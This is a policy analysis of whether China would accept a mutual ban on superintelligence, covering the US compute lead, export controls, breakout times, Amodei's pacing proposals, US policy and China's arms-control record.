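A ban that stopped China from overtaking the United States would also stop the United States from pulling further ahead, so each country could see it as a victory for the other. On one reading, it would keep China in second place, with fewer chips and weaker models, for as long as the treaty lasted. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) raises this problem for deals that would only slow AI down. He expects China to refuse any deal that puts it "permanently in second place", and thinks the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

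The opposite view is that a ban would help the country that was behind. Scher and colleagues at MIRI admit that the agreement they propose "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Some critics make a similar objection to milder plans. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to a proposal that would let American companies keep training new models.

These readings conflict less than they seem to. A country in the lead has better AI today and a better chance of building ASI first. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would keep much of the first advantage and give up the second. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that ASI would kill whoever built it, the second advantage is not worth having. But a government that hopes to control ASI may see that advantage as the main reason to be ahead.

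### The size of the gap

Recent estimates mostly put China four to eight months behind, but they measure different things. In 2025, the MIRI team estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need six months to catch up if American companies stopped. In May 2026, McGuire estimated the overall American lead at eight months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models of any kind. This is only an indirect guide to China's lag. Many leading open models are Chinese, but Chinese companies may have better ones that they haven't released. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Those skills matter to armies and spies, but a country could be close behind on hacking and further behind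 on scientific research.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, because AI improves more in the same time when progress is faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. If so, a country that is six months behind now is further behind in ability than one that was six months behind two years ago.

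The gap in hardware is wider. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15%. The data cover only part of the world's AI computers and stop in early 2025, so the five-to-one ratio is a rough estimate.

### Who would gain more from stopping

The earlier payoff example assumed an even race. If the United States would instead win 88% of the time, and both governments put the danger of catastrophe at 5%, a race is worth about +2 to the United States and −12 to China. A ban is worth 0 to both, so it would leave the United States slightly worse off than a race and China much better off. If both put the danger above about 7%, both do better with a ban, though China still gains more.

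China's leaders would see less benefit in a ban if they expected to catch up. If they thought the race was even, the ban would save them 5 points instead of 12. If they expected to become the 88% favourites themselves, they would be the ones giving up a good gamble. So their view of a ban may depend more on whether they think the gap is closing than on how large it is today.

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other companies will struggle to catch Anthropic and OpenAI, and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. Ma Jihua, a Chinese technology analyst, takes the opposite view in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). He says the United States will not be able to constrain China's progress. The estimates above can't settle the disagreement because they were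 made using different methods and do not form a trend. McGuire thinks Beijing believes it can catch up. If he is right, Beijing would probably see a ban as a loss, even if it would have lost the race without one.

### Models, chips and breakout

A ban could freeze the best existing models, each country's stock of chips and its ability to build superintelligence if it broke the ban. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States would start ahead on all three, but some of its advantages would last longer than others.

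The draft's training limit would apply to everyone, including companies that had not yet caught up. American companies could keep running their better models, while Chinese companies could not legally train models on the same scale to match them.

This lead would probably shrink anyway. Chinese developers could use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They could train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, on roughly 45 billion tokens (fragments of words) while staying just below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which training requires approval. The treaty's technical body might still decide that distillation counted as banned research, and American companies could try to stop rivals from collecting their models' answers.

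A ban would also make stealing American models more rewarding. A stolen model now falls behind the best within months, but under a ban it would remain among the best. Inspections would add to the risk of theft because, as Scher and colleagues accept, they could leak sensitive information. The American lead in models would therefore shrink once the treaty took effect.

The lead in chips might last longer, since chips can't be copied over the internet. Chips would also become more important once models stopped improving, because the country with more chips could run more copies of a model. The draft lets American owners keep their larger stock. Its council could cap total chip production, but that would not by itself give China a larger share. Without a cap, American companies could probably keep buying chips faster than Chinese companies. Chips wear out, so the balance would eventually depend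 on who received the replacements.

The stock of chips also determines how fast each country could break out. Suppose the United States had 500,000 H100-equivalents and China had 100,000, keeping the five-to-one ratio. If the treaty collapsed and each country ran all its chips at 40% of their rated speed, a single training run would take:

| Size of the run | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
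| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, like the largest runs of 2025 | About a month | About five months |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as large | About nine and a half months | About four years |

The same inspections would then protect the United States better than China. If detecting a violation and responding to it took three months, the United States could interrupt a Chinese run of the smaller size before it finished, but China could not interrupt an American one in time. China could reasonably object that equal rules had left it less secure.

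China would still be safer than in an open race, provided the ban held. But if it collapsed, the American advantage could grow from several months to several years, because both countries would start new training runs with unequal hardware. This is probably the strongest version of the Chinese complaint, and it doesn't depend on the United States planning to cheat.

### Why Amodei wanted to slow down and stay ahead

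Public argument over who would benefit began in September 2026, over a proposal short of a ban. Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he described four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

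Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He wanted to gain that time without giving up the American lead, but estimates of the size of that lead show why this is difficult.

A country that slows down alone cannot gain more time than the length of its lead without falling behind. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China continues at its usual pace. If American companies stop, China catches up in six months. If they slow to half speed, China catches up in a year, but by then the Americans have made as much progress as they would have in six months at full speed, so they have still gained only six months. Gaining a year or two would require a lead that long or a rival that also slows down. The United States could gain more time if Chinese companies relied heavily on copying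 American models, because they would then slow down too.

This helps explain why Amodei combined a slowdown with measures against China. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad. He also supported stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. McGuire estimates that tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months, which is about the time Amodei wanted.

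A ban on both countries would not require the United States to widen its lead, because China would have to stop at the same time. But someone who doubted that China would stop might want a wider lead as insurance, and China probably could not tell that motive from a wish to win.

The New Indian Express article uses the model by Roussel and colleagues to criticise Amodei's plan. It places the plan in the model's "Subversion" situation, in which the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. According to the article, this ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips.

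The model's thresholds are more favorable to Amodei's argument than that. A country that is far behind will pause, whatever its rival does, at a lower level of fear of catastrophe than an evenly matched country would, so a wider lead can persuade a frightened country to give up the race sooner. But when fear is lower still, a wider lead can do harm, because a country far behind would keep racing, while evenly matched rivals could keep a moratorium if they trusted each other. Widening the lead first is a sensible way to get a moratorium only if Beijing is already quite afraid.

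### How Beijing heard the proposal

In an editorial the next day, the party newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" intended to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The newspaper also accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from global AI governance.

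According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), a report from Paraguay, the Global Times editorial claimed that Amodei wanted to "strangle" China's AI development and widen the technological gap before negotiating a slowdown with Beijing. It cited his proposals on chip sales, distillation and model theft as evidence.

This was a hostile account of the essay, and Amodei had written that his steps need not come strictly in order. But the tension in his plan is real. McGuire openly recommends widening the lead before seeking limits. Chen's Global Times article also cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow down only as much as they could without their companies losing their lead over China. A Chinese official who read that could fairly conclude that the plan was meant to keep China behind.

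Amodei's language made this worse. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports his claim that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and quotes an expert who called such rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". China's Foreign Ministry was already complaining of fear-mongering.

Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, made the argument more calmly, telling Global Times that AI governance should not become a way to "lock in existing technological advantages". The research group Omdia thought Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to secure an American advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, a summary of a Guardian article of 20 September.

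Other commentators objected both to Americans who wanted to slow AI down and to those who wanted to keep going. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports that Chinese experts thought both camps were trying to contain China and preserve American technological dominance. Changing the speed of American development would not satisfy someone who believed this, though changing the terms on chips and decision-making might.

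Like the Foreign Ministry's reply, these reactions are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a ban that stopped both countries. The Global Times coverage agrees with part of MIRI's argument. The editorial warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, and Chen wrote that declaring a winner would not remove the shared risks. But both used these points to argue for including China, and neither called for a halt.

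### Terms that might answer the complaint

One possible answer is chip parity, meaning that the United States and China would hold about the same amount of AI hardware. On the 75% and 15% estimates, the United States could reach parity by shutting down four-fifths of its chips or transferring two-fifths of them to China. Alternatively, China could be allowed to build or buy chips until it had five times as many as it has now.

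These methods differ in how long breakout would take. In the example above, if both countries came down to 100,000 H100-equivalents, each would need about five months for the smaller run, so inspections with a three-month response time would protect them both. If China instead came up to 500,000, each country would need only about a month, and the same inspections would be too slow to protect either. The United States would lose AI services and waste investment under the first method, and would lose warning time under the second.

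Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which governments would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. That would remove most of the American head start in hardware and give both sides much longer to react. MIRI's draft doesn't require this step, because the team wanted to let people keep using existing AI. It would also require the United States to destroy the industry in which its companies have invested most heavily.

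The draft treaty already provides some joint control, since China and the United States would each have a veto on its council. But the veto does not settle what happens when the ban ends. If each country could resume its own work, the United States might restart with more chips and better models. It could also refuse to lift the ban while it remained ahead, although China could do the same or withdraw with a year's notice.

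A promise about how the ban would end might therefore matter to Beijing as much as any term of the ban itself. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only after creating a globally monitored AI project. If China had an equal part in running it, its current second place would not have to be permanent. But Washington would have to give up the chance of controlling ASI alone and share technology that it now tries to keep from China. Many American officials would find that harder to accept than a pause.

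Relief from export controls would be easier to begin, because Washington could sell chips in batches as inspectors confirmed that earlier ones were in declared facilities. The controls would also be less necessary while a ban was working, since nobody could legally use the chips to train larger models. But if the ban failed, the chips would still be in China, its breakout time would be shorter, and the United States would have lost one of its main ways to pressure Beijing.

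In his November essay, Amodei supports coordination with China on safety but still favours "holding the line on export controls". Keeping the controls may protect the United States if talks fail, but they are one of the main reasons Beijing gives for distrusting the talks.

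## American policy and what Washington could offer

President Trump's declared policy is to win the AI race, which a ban would end, and China cannot accept a ban that nobody offers. Some critics of American policy therefore conclude that Washington is the first obstacle to China signing one. They argue that the United States does not intend to offer a ban, which the public record supports. They also argue that its current policy makes Beijing less likely to believe any future offer, which is plausible but much harder to show.

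### Dominance as the goal

In January 2025, days after taking office, President Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI. He also revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, lists the two countries' growing competition in AI among the main obstacles to talks between them.

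In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which says in its introduction that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must have the most powerful systems in the world. The plan's foreign policy chapter tells officials to deny adversaries advanced computing power and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It says allies should copy American export controls, and Washington should consider tariffs on those that sell China what American companies may not. The chapter also recommends against relying solely on "multilateral treaty bodies" to control technology.

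The plan orders government testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it supports research into controlling AI. American agencies would do this work themselves, partly to learn what rivals' models might soon be able to do.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected any attempt by international bodies to control or govern AI worldwide, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. A month later, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive".

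At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He called superintelligence "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. The next day he repeated that whoever wins SI wins.

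Kratsios and the diplomats were objecting to international bodies, which leaves some room for a deal between two governments. The American statement at the UN even included an offer to "engage with countries". MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States a veto on a two-member council, so Trump could present it as his own bargain with Xi. Foreign inspectors in American data centres would be much harder to reconcile with American policy, because the UN statement also included a demand that AI governance respect national sovereignty. So would a limit on training, because Trump has refused "anything to control or stifle SI". But he was talking about AI in general and not specifically about ASI, as were the Chinese officials who reject a general slowdown.

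### Chips, data centres and supply chains

Beijing's complaints about containment are mostly about export controls, which require companies to get a licence from the US Commerce Department before selling certain goods abroad. The controls on advanced chips and related technology have changed direction several times in two years:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts countries into tiers | Tighter, but never enforced |
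| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce that rule | Looser |
| September 2025 | The Affiliates Rule extends the export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Tighter |
| November 2025 | The Commerce Department suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Officials start judging some chip sales to China case by case | Looser |
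| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that Chinese-owned companies outside China need licences too | Tighter |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely | Tighter |

The January 2026 change applied to chips shipped directly from the United States that scored below 21,000 on the Commerce Department's measure of processing performance, according to Compute Law Blog. Nvidia's H200, which scores about 16,000, was the most important chip to benefit. *Pax Silica*, a polemical essay by Turner, cites Reuters reporting that by May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy H200s. But the chips had not arrived, partly because of American licence conditions and partly because of pressure from the Chinese government to depend less on foreign chips.

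Chinese companies also appeared to be getting around the controls by obtaining advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, which prompted the May guidance. The Commerce Department said it was only clarifying a requirement from 2023 (Quartz, 2026). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that the guidance let companies that had already bought chips without a licence keep running them until further notice, and that it included no new enforcement measures. FDD also described growing demand for American chips from the Chinese military, so the controls have a purpose beyond holding back China's economy.

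The rule of 16 November 2026 mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), TechCrunch put that amount at about 750 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates also need licences, with exceptions for some American and pre-approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

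The rule is loose by the standards of a ban. Seven hundred and fifty H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, and the draft forbids unmonitored clusters of more than 16. But the rule's reporting requirements resemble those a ban would need. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that American companies using the exemption in five of those countries must file monthly reports on where their chips go, how many there are and who will use them. The Action Plan also proposes using features built into chips to confirm their location. American officials evidently think it reasonable to track AI chips closely in other countries, and MIRI's draft would apply similar tracking to chips in the United States.

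The day before the chip rule came out, the United States signed a declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain under Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. The signatories promised to jointly protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and to set up working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience", according to a State Department statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The declaration does not name China, but Tseng notes in The Epoch Times that it refers to "hostile actors" who might gain a military or economic advantage from such technologies.

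On its own, the declaration takes little away from China. Bean acknowledges in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics have called Pax Silica non-binding and unfocused, and two of the nine partners, Singapore and the UAE, need licences under the new chip rule. But its purpose is fairly clear. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes it as a coalition to compete with China. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs it, presented it as part of a "comprehensive victory" in the AI race. He complained that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash", which is very close to what Chinese officials say about American chip controls.

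### Why this might make China less willing

If an American president offered Beijing a ban, a Chinese leader would have to estimate, partly from American behaviour, how likely the United States was to stop. In the earlier payoff example, a leader who puts the danger at 20% should stop only if the rival is at least 40% likely to stop too. A government that has spent two years promising to win would seem tempted to cheat.

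Rhetoric is not a very reliable guide to what a government will do, however. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it four years later. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi the day after he rejected global regulation. A Chinese leader could reasonably discount much of what Trump says about winning, but would then have to discount what he says about guardrails too.

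American warnings about the danger may also look like tactics. Bessent's Treasury Department helped to write the November chip rule. If he told his Chinese counterpart in the AI dialogue that very large training runs could end in loss of control, the Chinese side would have to wonder whether he was sincere or wanted another way to limit their computing. Beijing already links safety to chip controls. At the Security Council in September 2025, China's vice minister Ma Zhaoxu called for AI to remain under human control and, in the same speech, condemned "erecting high fences around a small yard", according to a United Nations transcript. The Biden administration had described its technology controls as a small yard with a high fence.

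The controls also give China more reason to make its own chips. That makes a ban harder to agree, because a country with its own advanced chip industry has more to give up under MIRI's draft and less need of anything Washington could offer in return. The best evidence for this is the stalled H200 sales, since Beijing pressed its companies not to depend on the chips when Washington loosened the rules. But China wanted to make its own chips before the controls existed. It set targets for domestic production in 2015, seven years before the United States imposed its first sweeping controls on AI chips.

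Chinese officials would probably complain about the controls even if the controls had no effect on Beijing's view of a ban, because complaining might win concessions. So the complaints alone don't show that American policy is keeping China from supporting a ban. China has not proposed a ban either.

### The case for controls as leverage

Supporters of export controls on chips think the controls make China more likely to negotiate. On this view, a country that can buy all the chips it wants has no reason to accept limits on what it does with them. McGuire and Salib hope to use this kind of pressure to get a deal.

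The Affiliates Rule gives this view some support, because Beijing cared enough about the rule to bargain over it. When it took effect on 29 September 2025, China's Commerce Ministry called it "extremely egregious in nature", according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*, which also cites an estimate that the rule could reach thousands of subsidiaries. The US Commerce Department suspended it about six weeks later, after trade talks with China (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). As part of the same truce, China suspended its own new controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics.

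But the bargain was about trade, and China had leverage of its own. Neither side accepted any limit on AI. There is no public evidence that China has given up an AI capability, or even declared a data centre, in return for chips. We can learn little from the November 2026 rule so far. Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump in Shenzhen, so controls evidently don't prevent modest talks. But he had been asking for those talks before the rule appeared, so the rule can't have been his reason for joining them.

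Export controls give Washington leverage only if Beijing knows what it could do to have them lifted. The Action Plan names no such conditions. It treats keeping computing power from adversaries as a goal in its own right and proposes extending the controls to the components of chip-making machines. Beijing can therefore expect the controls to continue whether or not it cooperates on safety, so they give it little reason to cooperate.

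Nobody has tried using chip controls as leverage for AI limits, so the leverage argument has not really failed. A fair test would be to offer a specific trade, such as licences for a fixed number of chips once China had declared its largest data centres and let inspectors count the chips in them. If China refused such trades while its companies were still short of chips, McGuire's pessimism about Beijing would look better founded. If it accepted, the controls would have gained the United States more than a lead of a few months. The chance to run this test may not last, because American chips become a weaker inducement as Chinese ones improve.

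### Would an American promise last?

Many Americans would welcome limits on AI. A majority backed a pause in the 2023 YouGov poll, though the poll is old and did not ask about a permanent treaty with China. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have called for a possible slowdown. Sanders and Casar have introduced their bill to ban ASI, but it has little chance of passing. Both parties want more scrutiny of chip exports, as Holland & Knight note, but those controls are meant to limit China, and a member of Congress could easily support them while opposing any limit on American laboratories.

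A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate has approved demanding arms treaties when the president and enough of the opposition wanted them, including Reagan's treaty with the Soviet Union, which passed by 93 votes to 5. But in 1999 it rejected a worldwide ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, although most Americans supported the ban in polls. A ban on superintelligence would face fierce lobbying because it would block the main business plan of some of the country's most valuable companies. Congress would also have to pass laws to create the new agency and punish violators.

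A president could avoid the Senate by signing a political agreement instead of a treaty, as President Obama did with Iran in 2015. Trump abandoned that deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. China had helped negotiate the deal, so its diplomats saw firsthand that a new American president could withdraw from a predecessor's agreement.

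Senate approval makes a commitment firmer but does not stop later presidents from withdrawing. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan had signed, in 2019. Trump cited Russian violations and the missiles that China, which was not a party, remained free to build.

If each new president had an 80% chance of keeping a ban on superintelligence, the ban would have about a 41% chance of surviving four changes of president, barely above what the Chinese leader in the example would need. This overstates the problem, because China would not have to commit for decades and could resume its own work if the United States left. But it would need enough warning, which the American advantage in chips makes harder to get, because the United States could finish a large training run well before China did.

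The United States has also made commitments that lasted, most clearly the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Under five presidents, the country admitted foreign inspectors and destroyed its declared stockpile, finishing in 2023. So it can give up a whole class of weapons, but the military no longer much wanted chemical weapons, while many American leaders think AI will decide the next century. Congress also gave the president the power to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If Congress did this with MIRI's draft, Beijing would probably demand the same right, and short-notice inspections would lose much of their value.

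### Offers that would be hard to fake

The easiest thing Washington could offer is a statement that it would stop developing ASI if China verifiably stopped too. No American president appears to have made one. The statement would signal to Beijing that a ban was available, and outsiders could then see whether Beijing objected to the ban or to the lack of an offer. But a president who meant to keep racing could say the same thing, so the statement alone would not persuade a suspicious government.

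Delaying a valuable project would be stronger evidence that the United States is serious. If the American lead is about eight months, as McGuire estimates, a two-month halt to the largest training runs would use up at most a quarter of it. China could not confirm the halt from satellite pictures, because a busy data centre may be serving customers rather than training a new model. Chinese experts would need some access to the data centres, which American companies would resist giving. Trump would also have to explain why he was stifling superintelligence.

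Relief from chip controls would be a bigger concession for the United States. The H200 episode suggests that finished chips may tempt Beijing less than American officials assume, because a later president could cut off the supply. Chip-making machines would probably tempt it more, since they would keep producing chips after relations worsened, at least until they needed foreign parts and servicing. But Washington would be least willing to sell them, because that continued production would help China build the stock of hardware that makes breaking a ban easier.

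Congress, unlike a president acting alone, could pass a law that froze the largest American training runs for as long as inspectors confirmed that China had frozen its own. A later president could not repeal that law without Congress, and American companies would have to obey it even if the White House talked about winning the AI race. According to news reports, the freeze in the Sanders–Casar bill depends on new American safety rules rather than on China's actions, so American companies might have to stop even if China continued, or might resume even if China had stopped.

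## China's record on arms control and inspections

If other countries froze AI development on the condition that China did too, the freeze would work only if China let foreign inspectors confirm that it had stopped. No country has ever inspected another's AI training, so the closest evidence is how China has responded to requests to limit its weapons. It has refused some treaties and kept to others, and for almost thirty years it has let international inspectors into its chemical plants.

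### From the first bomb to the test ban

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. China was a little over a year from its first test, which would be above ground, and it refused to join. Six days after the three powers finished their text, Beijing proposed that every country give up nuclear weapons entirely. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* lists the first steps it wanted, including closing all foreign military bases and ending underground tests too.

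China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, less than fifteen months after making that proposal. In a statement the same day, China (1964) called the 1963 treaty "a big fraud" that would consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly. It said it would not have needed to build the bomb if the world had accepted a complete ban on nuclear weapons.

Nobody can check that claim, because no nuclear power took up the offer. Chinese leaders may have sincerely preferred a world without nuclear weapons and built their own because nobody else would stop, as a state in an assurance game would. Or they may have proposed abolition because they expected a refusal, since the United States would have given up far more than China by closing foreign bases. Either way, an announcement from Beijing that it supported a ban on superintelligence would not by itself show that Chinese laboratories were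 going to stop.

In June 1966, China was still saying it would not join the nuclear test-ban treaty "under any circumstance", according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*. China has never joined, though it has not tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, and forbids them to all other members. China joined in 1992 as one of the five. It gave up little, because it kept its arsenal and opened to inspectors only the civilian nuclear sites it chose. Even so, China issued a statement of reservations when it joined, as the Chinese diplomat Sha Zukang recalled in a discussion published by the Wilson Center (2016).

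China gave up more under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions. It kept testing during the negotiations. A Canadian delegate complained at the Conference on Disarmament (1996) that China had just carried out one test and intended to carry out another before it stopped. China held that last test in July and signed the treaty in September. By then it had tested about 45 times and the United States more than 1,000, so China accepted a freeze that left it with far less testing experience than its main rival. This is the best precedent for China agreeing to stop while it is behind, although it had presumably learned what it most needed from the final tests.

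The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. China and the United States are among them, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to USAfrica's *China rejects U.S. push to join nuclear talks with Russia* (2025). The Independent reported that Sha Zukang, China's negotiator, promised that China would not test while its legislature considered the treaty. American officials have since accused China of small secret tests, which China denies.

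### Why China stays out of nuclear talks

American and Chinese officials held a rare round of nuclear arms control talks in November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended further rounds in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. MIRI's draft treaty has a two-member council that can act only when Washington and Beijing agree, so if China stopped attending whenever the two countries quarrelled over Taiwan, the council could not approve an inspection or update a limit. But China gave up little by suspending talks that had produced nothing, and it might hesitate to obstruct a treaty that it needed for its own safety.

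China's standing position is that its nuclear arsenal is too small for it to accept three-way limits with the United States and Russia. In August 2025 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Chinese and American nuclear forces were "not at the same level at all", according to The Telegraph India's *China says trilateral nuclear disarmament talks with US, Russia 'unreasonable'*. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that in October 2026 his colleague Mao Ning repeated that the demand for China to join was unfair and unrealistic "at the current stage".

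China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States or Russia. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. But China's arsenal has grown by about half since January 2023, when the institute put it at 410.

The argument is a good one against proportional cuts to all three arsenals, but weaker against a common ceiling. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. A three-way limit at that level would have let China more than double its arsenal. Beijing probably also objects to the inspections, since a country with few missiles relies more on hiding their locations from rivals.

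China would have less reason to object to inspections of its AI industry on these grounds, because satellites can already find large data centres. But a register of smaller clusters would give a list of targets to any rival that had reserved the right to bomb them. Beijing could also apply to chips its nuclear principle that the countries with the most weapons should cut first. The United States would then have to cut before China, because it has perhaps five times as much AI computing.

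### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump had wanted a new nuclear treaty that included China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), but he did not get one. The three leaders instead issued a short declaration, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It covers reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war, which the leaders agreed "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

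The declaration contains no arms-control commitments and does not mention AI. It sets no date for the dialogue, and Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The sentence about nuclear war repeats one that the five recognised nuclear powers issued in January 2022, and China kept adding warheads afterwards.

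The summit is some evidence that China will discuss a shared danger at the highest level and still refuse limits. It is weaker evidence about a ban on superintelligence, because all three leaders think they can live with nuclear weapons and none was trying to abolish them.

### When China has joined

The main cases look like this:

| Agreement | China's position at the time | What China did |
|---|---|---|
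| Partial test ban, 1963 | Had not yet tested a bomb | Refused, and tested the next year |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Would not have to admit inspectors | Joined in 1984 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Could keep its nuclear weapons | Joined in 1992 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Had just finished its own tests | Signed, but has not ratified |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declared no stockpile, but had a large chemical industry | Joined in 1997 and admits inspectors |
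| Three-way nuclear limits | Has about an eighth as many warheads as the United States | Refuses |

China has generally joined arms control agreements once it had the weapon in question or when the terms required it to give up little. This is also true of the smaller nuclear agreements. For example, its government says it is ready to sign the protocol to a treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia, where China keeps none.

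Like China, France refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and tested nuclear weapons until 1996, so this pattern is not specific to China or to communist states. Both countries had developed their weapons later than the superpowers and suspected that the early treaties would keep them from catching up. The United States and the Soviet Union had already carried out hundreds of atmospheric tests before they agreed to stop.

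If Beijing follows its usual practice, its response will depend heavily on which past treaty it thinks a ban on superintelligence resembles. A ban could look like the 1963 test ban treaty, because China would have to stop before it had caught up. One difference is that four countries already had the bomb in 1963, while nobody has superintelligence. McGuire's prediction that China will refuse while it hopes to catch up fits the nuclear record well. An agreement signed once Chinese models were about as good as American ones would also fit that record, but by then both countries might be much closer to superintelligence.

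### Two violations and how they came to light

Most of the treaties China has joined were easy for it to keep, so they are weak evidence of what it would do under a treaty it was tempted to break. The Soviet Union faced that temptation in the 1970s, and some Chinese factories did in the 2010s.

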